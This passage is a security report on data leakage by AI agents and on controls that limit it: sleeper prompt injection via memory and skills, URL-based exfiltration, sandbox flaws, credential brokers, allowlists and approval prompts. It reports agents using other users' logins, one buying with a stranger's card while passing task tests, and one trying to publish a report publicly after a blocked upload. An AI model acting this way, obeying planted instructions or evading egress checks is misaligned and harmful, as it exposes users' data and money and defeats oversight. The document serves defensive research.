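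The owner's name must also be correct. When each line of the memory wrongly named the current user as the owner at the start, DeepSeek used the other person's login in 32 of 35 runs and Sonnet 5 did so in 30. The software should take the owner's name from the account that was logged in when it saved the note. Guessing the owner afterwards works poorly. A language model given a list of all the users identified the owner of 69% of unnamed notes, but it identified none of the owners whose username was a phone number.

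When the memory contained only the user's own logins, naming the owner in session notes slightly reduced task completion, by three to five tasks per model. The agents also relied less on these notes and looked up passwords again more often. Putting the owner's name at the start of an ordinary record avoided the extra lookups, but DeepSeek still had 4 runs with misuse and Sonnet 5 had 3.

So and colleagues recommend owner names as a second layer behind access control. The passwords stay in the context, so a person who asks for one might still get it, as with the deliberate extraction of shared memories. They did not test whether agents would reveal the passwords.

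### Instructions that wait in storage

An attacker can use stored text to affect a later session. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this a sleeper attack and divides it into two stages. In the planting stage, the agent reads a web page or tool result containing the attacker's text, and the software keeps that text, but nothing harmful happens yet. In the trigger stage, the user makes an ordinary request, the stored text returns to the context, and the agent acts on it.

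In a sleeper attack, the agent acts on the attacker's text during a later request, whereas in the injection attacks on Copilot it reads the text and acts on it during the same request. The later request may have nothing to do with the page that contained the text. A filter that checks only what the agent reads during that later request would find nothing suspicious, because the text is already in storage.

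The researchers tested 1,896 cases on seven models, mostly with simulated tools. The attacker's text could persist in the conversation history, in memory, or in a "skill", which is a saved procedure that the agent reuses. For comparison, they also ran attacks that took effect within a single request. The table shows the average success rates.

| What the attacker planted | Single request | Conversation history | Memory | Skill |
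|---|---|---|---|---|
| An instruction to carry out later | 8.8% | 27.0% | 32.4% | 39.2% |
| An instruction that first requires more information from the user | 0.5% | 25.7% | 31.5% | 39.0% |
| False information for the agent to rely on | 14.1% | 68.9% | 40.7% | 58.8% |

A model that resists immediate attacks may still be vulnerable to stored ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed only 6.2% of planted instructions within a single request, but 92.6% of those stored as skills. GPT-5.4 followed 3.7% within a single request and 35.2% of those stored in memory. One likely reason is that the model receives stored text as part of the agent's own notes or procedures, with little sign that it came from outside.

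These rates combine leaks of private data, which made up about a third of the scenarios, with other harms such as unauthorised payments or account takeovers. The tools were mostly simulated, but the attacks also succeeded about 40% of the time on each of two models in OpenCode, a real agent framework, with working files, databases and web requests.

An attack that fails in one session can succeed in a later one if the agent saved the attacker's text. Li and colleagues took failed attacks in which the agent had saved the text and triggered them again in a new session. With Qwen3.5-Plus, 41.0% of the instructions saved to memory had worked at the original attempt, and the total rose to 85.6% after the extra attempt, without the attacker planting anything new. A company that sees an attack fail should therefore check what the agent saved.

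The researchers also tried three defences on four of the models. The best one monitored incoming content and blocked unsafe changes to memory and skills, which reduced the overall attack success rate from 31.8% to 16.4%.

Separating customers' memories would limit a sleeper attack but not prevent it. An instruction planted in one chat could affect only the customer whose agent saved it, rather than every later customer, as it could in the shop's pooled memory. But that customer's agent could still leak her data if it had saved an instruction from a malicious page the week before.

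### Why many tests miss this route

Researchers often clear an agent's memory between test tasks so that one task can't affect the next. This makes results easier to reproduce, but it also removes the shared state through which data would leak. In *Position*, Siu, He and colleagues (2026) call these tests "snapshot" benchmarks and argue that tests designed this way can't detect such leaks.

In one example, a legal research agent helps a lawyer on Monday with a case involving a witness whose identity is sealed. On Friday, a lawyer from another team asks the agent an unrelated question about precedent, and the agent mentions the witness. The agent was allowed to learn the name on Monday, and its answer on Friday seems merely thorough, so a tester has to compare the two sessions to see the leak.

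In the formula for stolen logins, clearing the memory sets Pr[*E*] to zero, so Pr[*S*] is also zero regardless of how the model behaves. In 500 runs without memory, So and colleagues found no agent acting in another person's account, although the same models did this in most runs of the stress test.

Many existing benchmarks still evaluate agents within a single session, according to *Momento* (2026), which introduces tasks that depend on earlier ones. To find leaks, a tester needs to keep the memory between tasks and also have a record of who may see what, because some sharing is proper. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) represents these permissions as a graph, in which user A has a link to calendar A but not to calendar B. If data from calendar B appears in user A's session, the tester can count a violation even if the agent did what user A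 asked.

Checking only whether the agent completed the task can miss such a violation. In the AppWorld tests, 29 runs by DeepSeek, Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 passed the official check while using another person's login. The researchers had full records for 28 of these runs, and in 19 of those, the agent had changed the other person's account. In one run, DeepSeek bought the earbuds the user had asked for but paid with a stranger's saved card, and it passed all nine of the task's tests.

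## Which controls limit the data an agent can reach?

The agent that bought earbuds with a stranger's card could not have done so, however the model behaved, if the software had not given it the stranger's login. A company can likewise set fixed limits on the records, tools, credentials and files an agent can use, so that the model's judgement matters only within those limits.

### Why a limit outside the model holds

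An instruction such as "never look up another customer's order" makes a forbidden tool call less likely, but the model may still request one. Because other software has to carry out the request, a check in this execution layer can refuse it. An attacker who completely fools the model can therefore make any call the software allows, but no others, so the worst outcome depends on which calls the company allows.

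Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that programmers defeated SQL injection by separating commands from data rather than by getting better at spotting malicious queries. Many defences for agents instead train the model to resist planted instructions or try to detect them. The paper cites a test of twelve such defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. Attackers who adapted to each defence beat most of the twelve more than 90% of the time.

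Security engineers call such a check a *reference monitor*, an idea from the 1970s. It has to check every access, resist tampering, and be small enough for people to verify. Agent systems often fail the first condition. If the shop's lookup tool checks permissions but the agent can also run commands on the database server, the agent can bypass the check. A reference monitor also enforces its rules even when they are wrong, so a carelessly written rule can consistently give the agent access to data it shouldn't have.

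### Checking the person who asks

The database did check permissions before it released order 4418, but it checked the agent's account. To check the customer instead, the shop has to carry her identity all the way to the database:

1. The customer logs in to the shop's website, which issues a *token*, a signed record that contains her customer number and soon expires.
2. The model produces a tool call that contains only an order number.
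3. The software attaches the token from her login. The model neither receives the token nor writes it.
4. The database compares the customer number on each order with the one in the token, and returns only the orders that match.

The third step is the easiest for developers to get wrong. If the model filled in the customer number, a stranger could claim to be another customer, and the model might enter that customer's number. The database would then apply its rule correctly but for the wrong person.

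Suppose the shop holds 60,000 orders and this customer has placed seven.

| Situation | One account that reads every order | A token that reads one customer's orders |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger, logged in as himself, asks about order 4418 | The record enters the context, and the model decides what to reveal | The database returns nothing |
| A planted instruction requests the week's orders during her chat | The agent can fetch all of them | The agent can fetch at most her seven |
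| The agent emails the manufacturer about her kettle | It can paste in her whole record | It can paste in her whole record |
| The software retrieves another customer's note from shared memory | The note enters the context | The note enters the context |

The token prevents direct extraction of other customers' orders, however a user phrases the question. It reduces the number of orders that could leak indirectly from 60,000 to seven. It does not protect shared memory, which has to be isolated separately.

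The protection is weakest for staff. When the shop's manager asks for a summary of complaints, her token gives the agent access to every order, so a planted instruction can make the agent read any of them. ServiceNow's agents already ran with the rights of whoever started the task, which helped the attacker when an administrator started one.

The check also makes the agent less convenient to use. A customer who ordered as a guest has no login, and a son tracking his mother's parcel has the wrong login. The shop could send a code to the email address on the order, but some people will give up. The agent also can't answer questions that span customers, such as "do many people return this kettle?", without a separate tool that returns a count and no names.

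### Giving each task only the tools it needs

The kettle email leaked a phone number because the lookup tool returned whole records. If the shop replaced it with one tool for delivery status and another for product details, the agent could fetch the model number without the phone number, which would prevent this particular leak. However, the shop would have more tools to build and maintain, and a customer with an unusual problem may need a field that no tool returns.

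A company can also change the agent's permissions from one task to the next. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes software that checks every tool call against a list of rules about tool names and their arguments. For the manager's request, the rules might allow the agent only to read today's complaints. The hidden line in one complaint could still make the model call tools to fetch the week's orders and send an email. Neither call would match a rule, so Progent would block both and tell the agent to continue with the manager's task.

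Writing such rules by hand for every request would be impractical, so a language model writes them. It drafts the first policy from the user's request alone, before any outside text can influence it. But some tasks need permissions that the first policy doesn't grant. In the paper's example, a user asks the agent to carry out the to-do list in an email, and the agent learns only from the email that it has to read other messages and post a summary on Slack. The language model then proposes a new policy, but a planted instruction may have influenced it by then.

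Progent therefore doesn't trust the proposal. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that the current policy *P* allows, a new policy *P*′ takes effect automatically only if

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*),

meaning that it allows nothing new. A solver, a program that settles logical questions of this kind, makes the comparison. Any policy that would allow something new needs approval, either from a person or under a rule set in advance. In tests, 6% of the updates did.

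Several groups have measured Progent's benefits and drawbacks. Shi and colleagues used AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel and office tasks with planted instructions. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) reports that evaluation's task-completion figures. Narisetty and colleagues reran part of AgentDojo with a small open-weight model. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) introduces 60 harder tasks in which the agent has to change its plan as it learns more. Each cell gives the rate without Progent, then with it.

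| Test and model | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 39.9% → 1.0% | 79.4% → 76.3% | 54.0% → 61.3% |
| Part of AgentDojo, Qwen2.5-7B | 25.8% → 4.2% | not given | 45.2% → 27.1% |
| AgentDyn, GPT-4o | 37.8% → 1.7% | 53.3% → 6.7% | 55.5% → 5.8% |
| AgentDyn, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.6% → 1.6% | 51.7% → 25.0% | 57.0% → 16.1% |
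| AgentDyn, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.9% → 0.0% | 60.0% → 13.3% | 55.4% → 10.6% |

In their own tests of Progent, Shi and colleagues assumed a careless user who approves every request for new permissions, and the results still look excellent. When a person reviewed the policies properly, no attack succeeded. On ASB, a second set of tests, Progent cut the attack success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%.

But these figures are weaker evidence about limits on what an agent can read than about limits on what it can do. In the AgentDojo tests, the agent could always use read-only tools that the researchers considered non-sensitive. The attacks included unauthorised payments and other harms as well as leaks.

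Agents using Progent complete far fewer tasks on AgentDyn than on AgentDojo. Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to revise its plan, so a policy written at the start is usually right. AgentDyn's tasks offer an average of 33 tools, and Progent struggled to choose the right permissions among them. Its mistakes accumulated until it had blocked almost every useful tool. This probably also explains some of the low attack success rate, since an agent that can finish only 7% of its tasks is also less able to carry out an attacker's instructions.

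A different design can reduce task completion by less. The system in *DRIFT* (2025) also writes rules at the start but checks departures from the plan as they arise. With GPT-4o on AgentDyn, it let 0.8% of attacks through and completed 30.0% of tasks, which is still a large drop from 53.3%. The models in the table are old, and newer ones may write better policies, although Li and colleagues report that existing defences also struggled when the agent ran on GPT-5.1 or Claude Sonnet 4.5.

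Writing policies also takes computing time. In the rerun by Narisetty and colleagues, Progent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. They then tried to trick the policy-writing model into granting permissions. This attack succeeded 2.6% of the time, less often than the standard attack, but they warn that it may have been weak. Their employer, LaunchSafe, builds security tools on the same principle, and nobody has peer-reviewed the work.

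The trade-off is easier for the kitchenware shop than AgentDyn suggests, because the shop's agent does a few predictable jobs and people could write and test the rules for each one. A personal assistant that might do anything has no fixed set of jobs to write rules for.

Per-task policies block any leak that requires a tool call outside the task, including most injection attacks that make an agent email data to an outsider. They reduce other leaks but don't eliminate them. Shi and colleagues exclude from Progent's scope attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs and attacks that affect only the agent's text. If a task allows the agent to read a record, Progent won't stop it from repeating the record in its answer. Progent also wouldn't stop the shop's software from adding another customer's note to the context, because the software retrieves notes without a tool call.

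### Keeping passwords out of the context

An agent usually needs a password or key to use another company's service. Once that credential is in the agent's context, the agent can leak it. One agent copied a live database password into a guide for new employees.

Among the recommendations in Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* is to isolate authentication information from the model. A *credential broker*, also called a credential proxy, can do this by adding the key after the model has issued its call. Suppose the shop's agent makes refunds through a payment company:

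1. The model produces a tool call to refund £30 on order 4417. The call contains no key.
2. The software passes the call to the broker, a separate program that the agent can't open or change.
3. The broker checks that the call is for the payment company and requests a permitted operation. It then adds the key and sends the request.
4. The broker removes any credentials from the reply before the reply enters the context.

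The last step matters because some services respond to a login with a new access token, which would otherwise reach the model.

If the key exists only in the broker, a stranger can't talk the agent into revealing it, the agent can't paste it into an email, and it can't appear in a later session.

Keeping the payment key out of the agent's hands doesn't protect the data and money that the key gives access to. An attacker who fools the agent can't steal the key, but can still use the agent as a confused deputy to try to obtain a refund, because the broker adds the key to dishonest requests as well as honest ones.

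Singh and Srinivasa tested a closely related design. Their coding agent had to upload a status report to an approved service, and the test included a planted instruction to include a secret from a file the agent was allowed to read. When the agent ran in a sandbox without network access, both the attack and the uploads failed. Only 6 of 8 harmless runs succeeded in the first set of tests, and 12 of 24 in a larger set.

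The researchers then added a mediator outside the sandbox that forwarded the agent's requests to approved services. The uploads worked again, but the secret went out with them because the mediator checked each request's destination but not its contents. When the researchers made the mediator reject any request containing a complete line from the secret file, every harmless upload still succeeded, but two attacks in the larger set got through by sending only part of a line.

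These were small tests on one model, and the mediator didn't add credentials. Even so, a broker that approves requests by destination alone would have the same gap. A broker could have protected passwords by keeping them out of the file, but it couldn't have done that for a customer's address, which the agent may need to read.

A broker reduces an agent's usefulness only slightly when a service accepts requests from programs, but someone has to connect each service to the broker and decide which operations to permit. Services that expect a person to type a password into a web page are harder to support, because the broker has to enter the password without letting the agent read it. The broker also holds every key, so an attacker who breaks into it gets them all.

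### Isolating files, programs and applications

An agent installed on someone's computer can often open everything that person can. Isolation gives the agent a separate environment that contains only what it needs for its work. Li, Li and Li (2026) warn in *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* that weak sandboxing in agents like OpenClaw can let an attacker who compromises one part of the agent's software reach the rest.

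#### Browsers that reuse the owner's logins

For decades, web browsers have enforced the *same-origin policy*, which stops a script on one site from reading data from another site where the user is logged in. In January 2026, the security company Trail of Bits reported that several agentic browsers, in which an agent opens and uses pages for the user, didn't apply this limit to the agent.

These agents automatically reused the browser's cookies, the records that sites use to identify logged-in users. If a user asked for a summary of a malicious page, instructions on that page could make the agent open a second site in the user's name, copy private data and send it to the attacker. In another test, the attacker sent the user a direct message on Instagram. When the user asked for a summary of the page, the agent collected names of contacts or snippets of other messages.

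The missing boundary also let one malicious page make the agent log the user in to the attacker's account, where a user who didn't notice might type private information. Trail of Bits doesn't name the browsers because their makers declined to coordinate the disclosure, so an owner can't tell from the report whether a particular product is affected.

The simplest fix it recommends is to run the agent's tools in a separate browser with no cookies, history or saved data. This prevents theft from logged-in sites, because the agent isn't logged in to any. It also makes the agent much less useful, since it can no longer check its owner's orders or messages. The owner could log in to a site inside the separate browser when a task requires it, but this would bring back the risk for that site.

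As a longer-term solution, Trail of Bits proposes a same-origin policy for agents. The software would record the origin of everything in the context:

- With no outside content, the agent could make any request.
- With content from one site, it could make requests only to that site.
- With content from two or more, it could make none, because nobody could tell which site had influenced the model.

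This approach would rule out some ordinary tasks, although Trail of Bits calls it flexible. For example, an agent that had opened one shop's page to check the price of a kettle couldn't open a rival's page to compare. Data could still leak within a single site, as it did on Instagram, if the agent can post where the attacker can read.

#### Keeping applications apart

An assistant that connects to several applications usually puts their descriptions and data into one context. *IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) instead gives each application its own environment with its own copy of the model. A central program, the hub, sends each request to the right application. If one application needs something from another, the hub first prompts the user for permission, and adds a warning when the exchange looks malicious.

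One example in the IsolateGPT paper involves no attacker. A user told a medical application about his heart surgery, then asked a travel application to book a flight. The travel application had asked for any personal information already on record. Without IsolateGPT, the model included the surgery in the booking. With IsolateGPT, the user refused permission to share data, so nothing passed between the applications, but he had to re-enter his name and other details.

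The researchers ran 1,598 attacks on both systems, using GPT-4. In the ordinary system, 20.2% succeeded. In IsolateGPT, 7.6% reached a permission request, each of which carried a warning. Users could have stopped all of these attacks by refusing every request, but might have stopped none if they always agreed. The protection therefore depends partly on whether users keep reading the warnings, and they may stop after seeing many of them.

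IsolateGPT completed its test tasks as correctly as the ordinary system, with a performance overhead under 30% for about three-quarters of queries. This suggests that this approach has smaller drawbacks than Progent did on AgentDyn, but the two tests used different tasks, and the overhead figure doesn't include the burden of permission requests. Isolating applications reduces indirect leakage between them but doesn't stop an application from leaking data it already holds.

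#### When the sandbox is weak

A sandbox is software, and people can misconfigure it. Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, describe two commercial agent products that their team at IBM Research tried to break into during 2025. The first helped programmers fix bugs. Anyone allowed to report a bug could plant instructions in the report that could make the agent run the attacker's commands when a programmer asked it to look at the bug.

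The developers had allowed only certain commands, but some of those could start other commands. The agent ran in a container, a common form of sandbox, but the container could still access the company's cloud storage. That storage held copies of other repositories that customers had connected to the product, so an attacker who began with one bug report could reach unrelated code.

The second product let customers build their own agents and run code. Its container could connect freely to the internet and held certificates and details of internal services. Its storage also persisted between runs, so one customer might find files another had left behind. Using a fresh sandbox for each session prevents this only if the software deletes the previous sandbox.

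In May 2026, the data-security company Cyera disclosed flaws in OpenClaw's sandbox as well. Stricter sandboxes exist, but they can block the agent's real work. *AgentBouncer* (2026) presents a system that checks the requests a coding agent's programs make to the operating system. The paper reports that the alternatives it tested either let more attacks through than its own system did or greatly reduced the number of tasks the agent finished. With any sandbox, a company can limit the damage from an escape by keeping other customers' files and long-lived keys off the machine that runs the sandbox.

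## Which controls limit where an agent can send data?

The shop's agent has to read the order to handle a complaint about a cracked kettle, so it will always have access to some private data. The shop can still limit where the agent sends that data. Security engineers call any flow of data out of an agent's environment *egress*. Different software handles each egress route, so each route needs its own control.

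| Exit | Control | What the control costs |
|---|---|---|
| Web requests | A list of permitted sites, checked again after every redirect | Access to most of the web |
| Links and images in the answer | A display that loads no outside images, or only addresses that are already public | Pictures, and links made for one user |
| Emails and messages | A rule about who may receive them | Contact with anyone new |
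| Shared files | Sharing only with named people | Easy publishing |
| Logs | Software that removes sensitive values before it saves an entry | Detail that investigators may need |

### The silent egress experiment

Many assistants fetch a web page as soon as someone mentions its address, and add the page's title and description to the context. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) tested whether instructions planted in such a page could make an agent send out a secret while its answer looked normal.

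1. The researchers put a made-up secret, such as an access key, in the agent's context.
2. The user asked for a summary of a web page.
3. The software fetched the page and added its text to the context, including an instruction to send the secret to the attacker's server.
4. If the model obeyed, it produced a web request with the secret in the address, then wrote the summary.

The instruction was in the page's title, description, body or link text. The agent reached the page either directly or through *redirects*, replies that send a visitor to another address. The instruction asked for the secret either whole or in four parts. The researchers ran each of these 16 combinations 30 times, for 480 runs.

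The agent contacted the attacker's server in 423 runs, or 88% (the paper's summary gives the probability as about 0.89). It never did in 120 runs with harmless pages. In 95% of the successful attacks, the final answer gave no sign of the leak, so a filter on final answers would have missed it.

The agent contacted the server in 99% of runs when the instruction asked for the whole secret and in 77% when it asked for parts. The paper's other figures for divided secrets are less reliable. It reports sensitive data in the first request in 26% of those runs but in the first three requests in only 16%, which is impossible because the first three include the first.

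The researchers then tested each defence 30 times against one of the simplest attacks, which asked for the whole secret in the body of the page.

| Defence | Agent tried to send data | Data got out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| An instruction to treat web content as data, not commands | 67% | 67% |
| Tags that mark web content as untrusted | 100% | 100% |
| The instruction and the tags | 57% | 57% |
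| A list of permitted domains | 100% | 0% |
| "Redirect detection" | 83% | 0% |
| A filter for words such as "password" in the address | 23% | 0% |
| A filter for random-looking values in the address | 0% | 0% |

The instruction and the tags work only if the model follows them, and more than half of the attacks succeeded even with both. The list of permitted domains stopped every attempt, but it was certain to because the researchers used an attacker's domain that was clearly not on the list.

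The other three results are weaker evidence. "Redirect detection" blocked numeric addresses, unusual domain endings and suspicious words such as "collect", which appears in the paper's sample attack address, but it didn't follow redirects. The two filters act after the model has written its request, so they shouldn't change how often the model tries, yet attempts fell to 23% with one filter and to zero with the other. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoids random-looking values when such monitoring is active, but they don't explain how it would detect the monitoring.

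The agent ran on qwen2.5:7b, a small model with 7 billion parameters. The conditions also favoured the attacker, because the secret was already in the context and the standing instructions described little besides the tool. The experiment therefore can't show how often current agents would obey such a page. Lan and colleagues argue that larger models might do worse because they follow instructions more reliably, and the larger Llama model in *Whispers in the Machine* leaked more than the smaller ones.

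Newer models vary widely in how well they resist planted instructions. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, with 72 planted-instruction scenarios run ten times each. Without extra safeguards, attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average against Anthropic's latest models and 19.03% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

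A test of a single small model can show that data may leave through a tool call while the answer looks harmless. The result for the list of permitted domains should also hold for any model, because the software enforces that list even after the model has been fooled.

### Lists of permitted destinations

A list of permitted destinations, or *allowlist*, works best when the software refuses everything else by default. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) also recommends blocking addresses inside the company's own network unless the agent needs them, because an agent running there can reach services that outsiders can't.

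For emails and payments, the software can take the permitted destination from the user's request. If the manager asks the agent to email the complaints summary to her deputy, the software would accept only the deputy's address under the rules in *Environment Steering* (2026). A planted instruction might alter the summary but couldn't redirect it.

This doesn't work when the user leaves out the destination. If the manager says "pay this bill", the account number is in the bill. The software can then require the number to come from that bill and scan the bill for planted instructions, but this protection is weaker because the scan may miss some.

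A recipient rule also doesn't limit what a permitted recipient gets. The kettle's manufacturer would be on the shop's list, so the email with the customer's phone number would still go out.

An allowlist can fail even when the attacker's own site isn't on it. A permitted site may redirect a request elsewhere, so the software has to check each new address. A list can also go out of date. Willison describes how Salesforce let users' browsers load images only from approved sites, but one approved domain had expired. Researchers registered it and showed that they could receive customers' sales contacts there.

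Leaks are harder to prevent when someone else can receive data through an approved service. EchoLeak got data out through a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any address passed to it. File-storage and code-hosting sites pose a similar risk because anyone can open an account. If the shop lets its agent upload files to such a site, a list of approved domains would also allow uploads to an attacker's folder there, so the software also has to check the account or folder.

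Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, now checks whether a code upload is going to a public, private or trusted location. In one internal case that involved no attacker, the agent failed to upload a report to a company drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. An automated check blocked the second upload.

The main drawback of an allowlist is that it blocks any site that isn't already on it. The shop's agent may need only two or three outside services, but an agent that researches holidays needs sites that nobody can list in advance.

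### Links and images

The simplest way to stop leaks through image addresses is to load no outside images. Microsoft did roughly this for Bing Chat in May 2023, according to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on a security researcher's blog. The researcher also reported the problem to OpenAI that year, but says there was little interest in fixing it.

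Messaging apps create the same risk when they fetch a linked page to show a preview. The security company PromptArmor warns that this can leak data without anyone clicking the link, and that OpenClaw agents used through Telegram are exposed by default. Developers can turn previews off in some apps. Willison (2024) passed on one researcher's advice that programs posting to Slack can turn them off for each message. Without a preview, readers have to open a link to see what it is.

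OpenAI found a list of trusted sites too crude for this job, partly because of redirects and partly because frequent warnings teach people to click through them. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a check on the exact address instead:

1. A separate program records public web addresses, as a search engine does, without access to anyone's conversations.
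2. When the agent is about to load an address, the software looks for an exact match in those records.
3. If it finds one, the page or image loads automatically.
4. If it doesn't, the agent tries another site or the user gets a warning.

An address that was public independently of the conversation is unlikely to contain the user's secrets. If an attacker makes the agent add a customer's phone number to an address, the new address almost certainly won't match any known public address.

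The check also stops some useful links. OpenAI's *ChatGPT generated links* gives the example of a link to a car-search site that is helpful because it includes private information, the user's home city of London. ChatGPT also asks for confirmation of every link to a site whose owner has asked OpenAI not to catalogue it. The software may show the user exactly what information from the conversation it is about to send, according to OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection*. The user can then judge whether that specific information should be sent.

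### Filters, canaries and logs

Outbound filters look for known secrets, or patterns such as card numbers, in messages and requests. They can catch an employee's mistake as well as an attack. But *Environment Steering* calls scanning the body of a message fragile, because it blocks legitimate messages that contain the protected value. For example, the manufacturer needs the customer's address to send a replacement kettle.

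A canary avoids most of these false alarms. The shop could add an invented customer to its order database and have the filter look for her name. No real task needs that record, so a match is strong evidence of a leak, and the software can stop the message and end the session. The canaries that Dragos sent to AI providers revealed theft only when someone later tried to use them. A canary doesn't protect a real customer if the agent sends only her record.

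Filters and canaries depend on recognising particular text, so they can miss data that the model has reworded, encoded or split up. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (2026) finds this weakness in tools that search for known secrets.

Data can leave through logs, which an agent's developers create themselves. *Data Leakage*, an article by the security company CrowdStrike, recommends masking each sensitive value in the logs or replacing it with a *token*, a meaningless stand-in (different from the login tokens described earlier). The software has to do this before it saves the log entry, a step that OpenClaw skipped.

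OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends recording who started a task, what the agent did, where it sent data, who approved it and what happened, with sensitive content reduced or removed. For the kettle email, the entry would include the order number and the manufacturer but omit the text. That protects the customer's privacy from curious technicians, but the log wouldn't show that the agent sent her phone number. The guide also says incident responders should be able to understand what data an agent sent. A company could keep the full text for a short time in a separate store that only investigators can open.

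### Asking a person first

The software can also pause a tool call until a person approves it. This would stop many leaks if people read the requests carefully, but they often don't.

Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission requests. Most of these requests are probably routine, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. The company therefore had a research firm study 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. During each session, one ordinary request changed into a clearly dangerous command.

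The testers blocked the commands only 13.6% of the time, and their rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated classifier, auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers blocked only six that auto mode allowed, so using both would have raised the rate to just under 90%.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic sells the product that the study favours, and not all of the dangerous commands were leaks. Even so, the decline over a session is what one would expect from *approval fatigue*, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve.

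*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports about agents and files. In 80, the software had approved actions automatically, in some cases because users had switched off approval prompts rather than answer hundreds in a session. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information to judge the action. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval prompts in commercial products show only a one-line command.

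Letting people set rules in advance may reduce the number of prompts. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this approach with 113 people who had no background in software. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group judged every action, another relied on a model to review the actions, and the third set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

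The group with rules saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18. Based on Yan's figures, it blocked about 40% of the unwanted actions, compared with about 60% for the group that judged each action. People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision. They approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in the group with rules.

The people who judged every action did much better than Anthropic's testers. But those people saw only 18 requests, more than a third of them unwanted, so they had less time to get tired and more reason to stay alert. This suggests asking for approval only for a few important actions, such as sending data to a new recipient.

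The prompt also has to include the information the person needs to decide. OpenAI advises showing the effect, the data or system involved and the destination, not just the name of a familiar service. The shop's manager might stop if the prompt reads "Send this customer's phone number to the manufacturer?", whereas "Send email?" gives her very little information.

Auto mode avoids most interruptions by having the classifier decide. Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside party, but its miss rate was 7% in tests with attacks by the safety company Apollo Research, down from 12% before Anthropic improved it. Those attacks were deliberately difficult, so the rate in ordinary use may be lower. OpenAI's guide advises against relying only on a reviewing model to prevent actions that must never happen automatically.

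### The Rule of Two

Developers can decide when an agent needs supervision by looking at what it is able to do. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on Willison's lethal trifecta and lists three properties:

- **[A]** The agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **[B]** The agent can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **[C]** The agent can change state or communicate externally.

Under the rule, an agent may have at most two of these properties in one session. If a task needs all three and can't continue in a new session with an empty context, a person must approve the agent's actions, or the developer must provide another reliable check. Property C is broader than Willison's "communicate externally" because it also covers changes such as deleting files.

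Meta applies the rule to an assistant that handles someone's email. The developer could remove A by letting the assistant read messages only from trusted senders, or remove B by running it in a test environment without real data. The developer could restrict C by letting the assistant write only to trusted recipients, or by having a person check each draft. Each option removes something the user probably wanted, such as help with messages from strangers.

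An agent's configuration can also change during a session. For example, the agent could search the web, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal files. The order matters because an instruction planted on a web page may still be in the agent's context when it reads the files.

*Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a post on the security blog mbgsec, welcomed the rule as a sign that "hard boundaries" were becoming popular. It also praised Meta for openly calling prompt injection an unsolved weakness when some people at Anthropic and OpenAI still claimed it could be fixed.

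Developers can check whether an agent follows the rule before they release it, without predicting what the model will do. But an agent that follows the rule can still disclose sensitive information. An agent that reads the shop's own order records and emails the manufacturer follows the rule because it has properties B and C but not A, yet it can still send the customer's phone number. Meta says the rule isn't sufficient protection against an agent's own mistakes.

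Even a fresh session can be unsafe if stored memory already contains a planted instruction. When an agent has all three properties, its safety may depend on human approval, which Anthropic's testers gave freely. Meta itself warns about users who blindly confirm.

### Lockdown Mode

ChatGPT users can turn off most outward communication with one setting. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced the setting for organisations in February, and OpenAI extended it to personal accounts in June. The setting limits browsing to saved copies of web pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. An attacker can still put an instruction on a web page for ChatGPT to request an address containing private data, but the request never reaches the attacker.

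The setting makes ChatGPT much less useful. It turns off agent mode and Deep Research, the feature that ShadowLeak exploited. ChatGPT also can't download files, and it may not show images in ordinary answers. Search results may be out of date or missing. OpenAI says most users don't need the setting and intends it for people such as executives and security teams.

According to OpenAI's help page, Lockdown Mode doesn't guarantee that data can't leave, and planted instructions can still make an answer wrong. The setting doesn't change memory or the ability to share a conversation. It also has no effect on network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which has its own settings for permitted domains and types of web request. Limiting Codex to requests that fetch a page would not be enough to keep data from leaving, because the page's address can itself contain the data.

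In workspaces that organisations manage themselves, administrators choose which apps and actions to allow, and the setting doesn't automatically disable every connected app. OpenAI considers reading through a trusted app less risky than writing, and ranks the risk of writing by who can see the result. It advises against any write action whose result an attacker could see. An administrator who followed this advice would not let an agent create calendar events that outsiders can read. The attack on Gemini exposed people's private meetings through such events.

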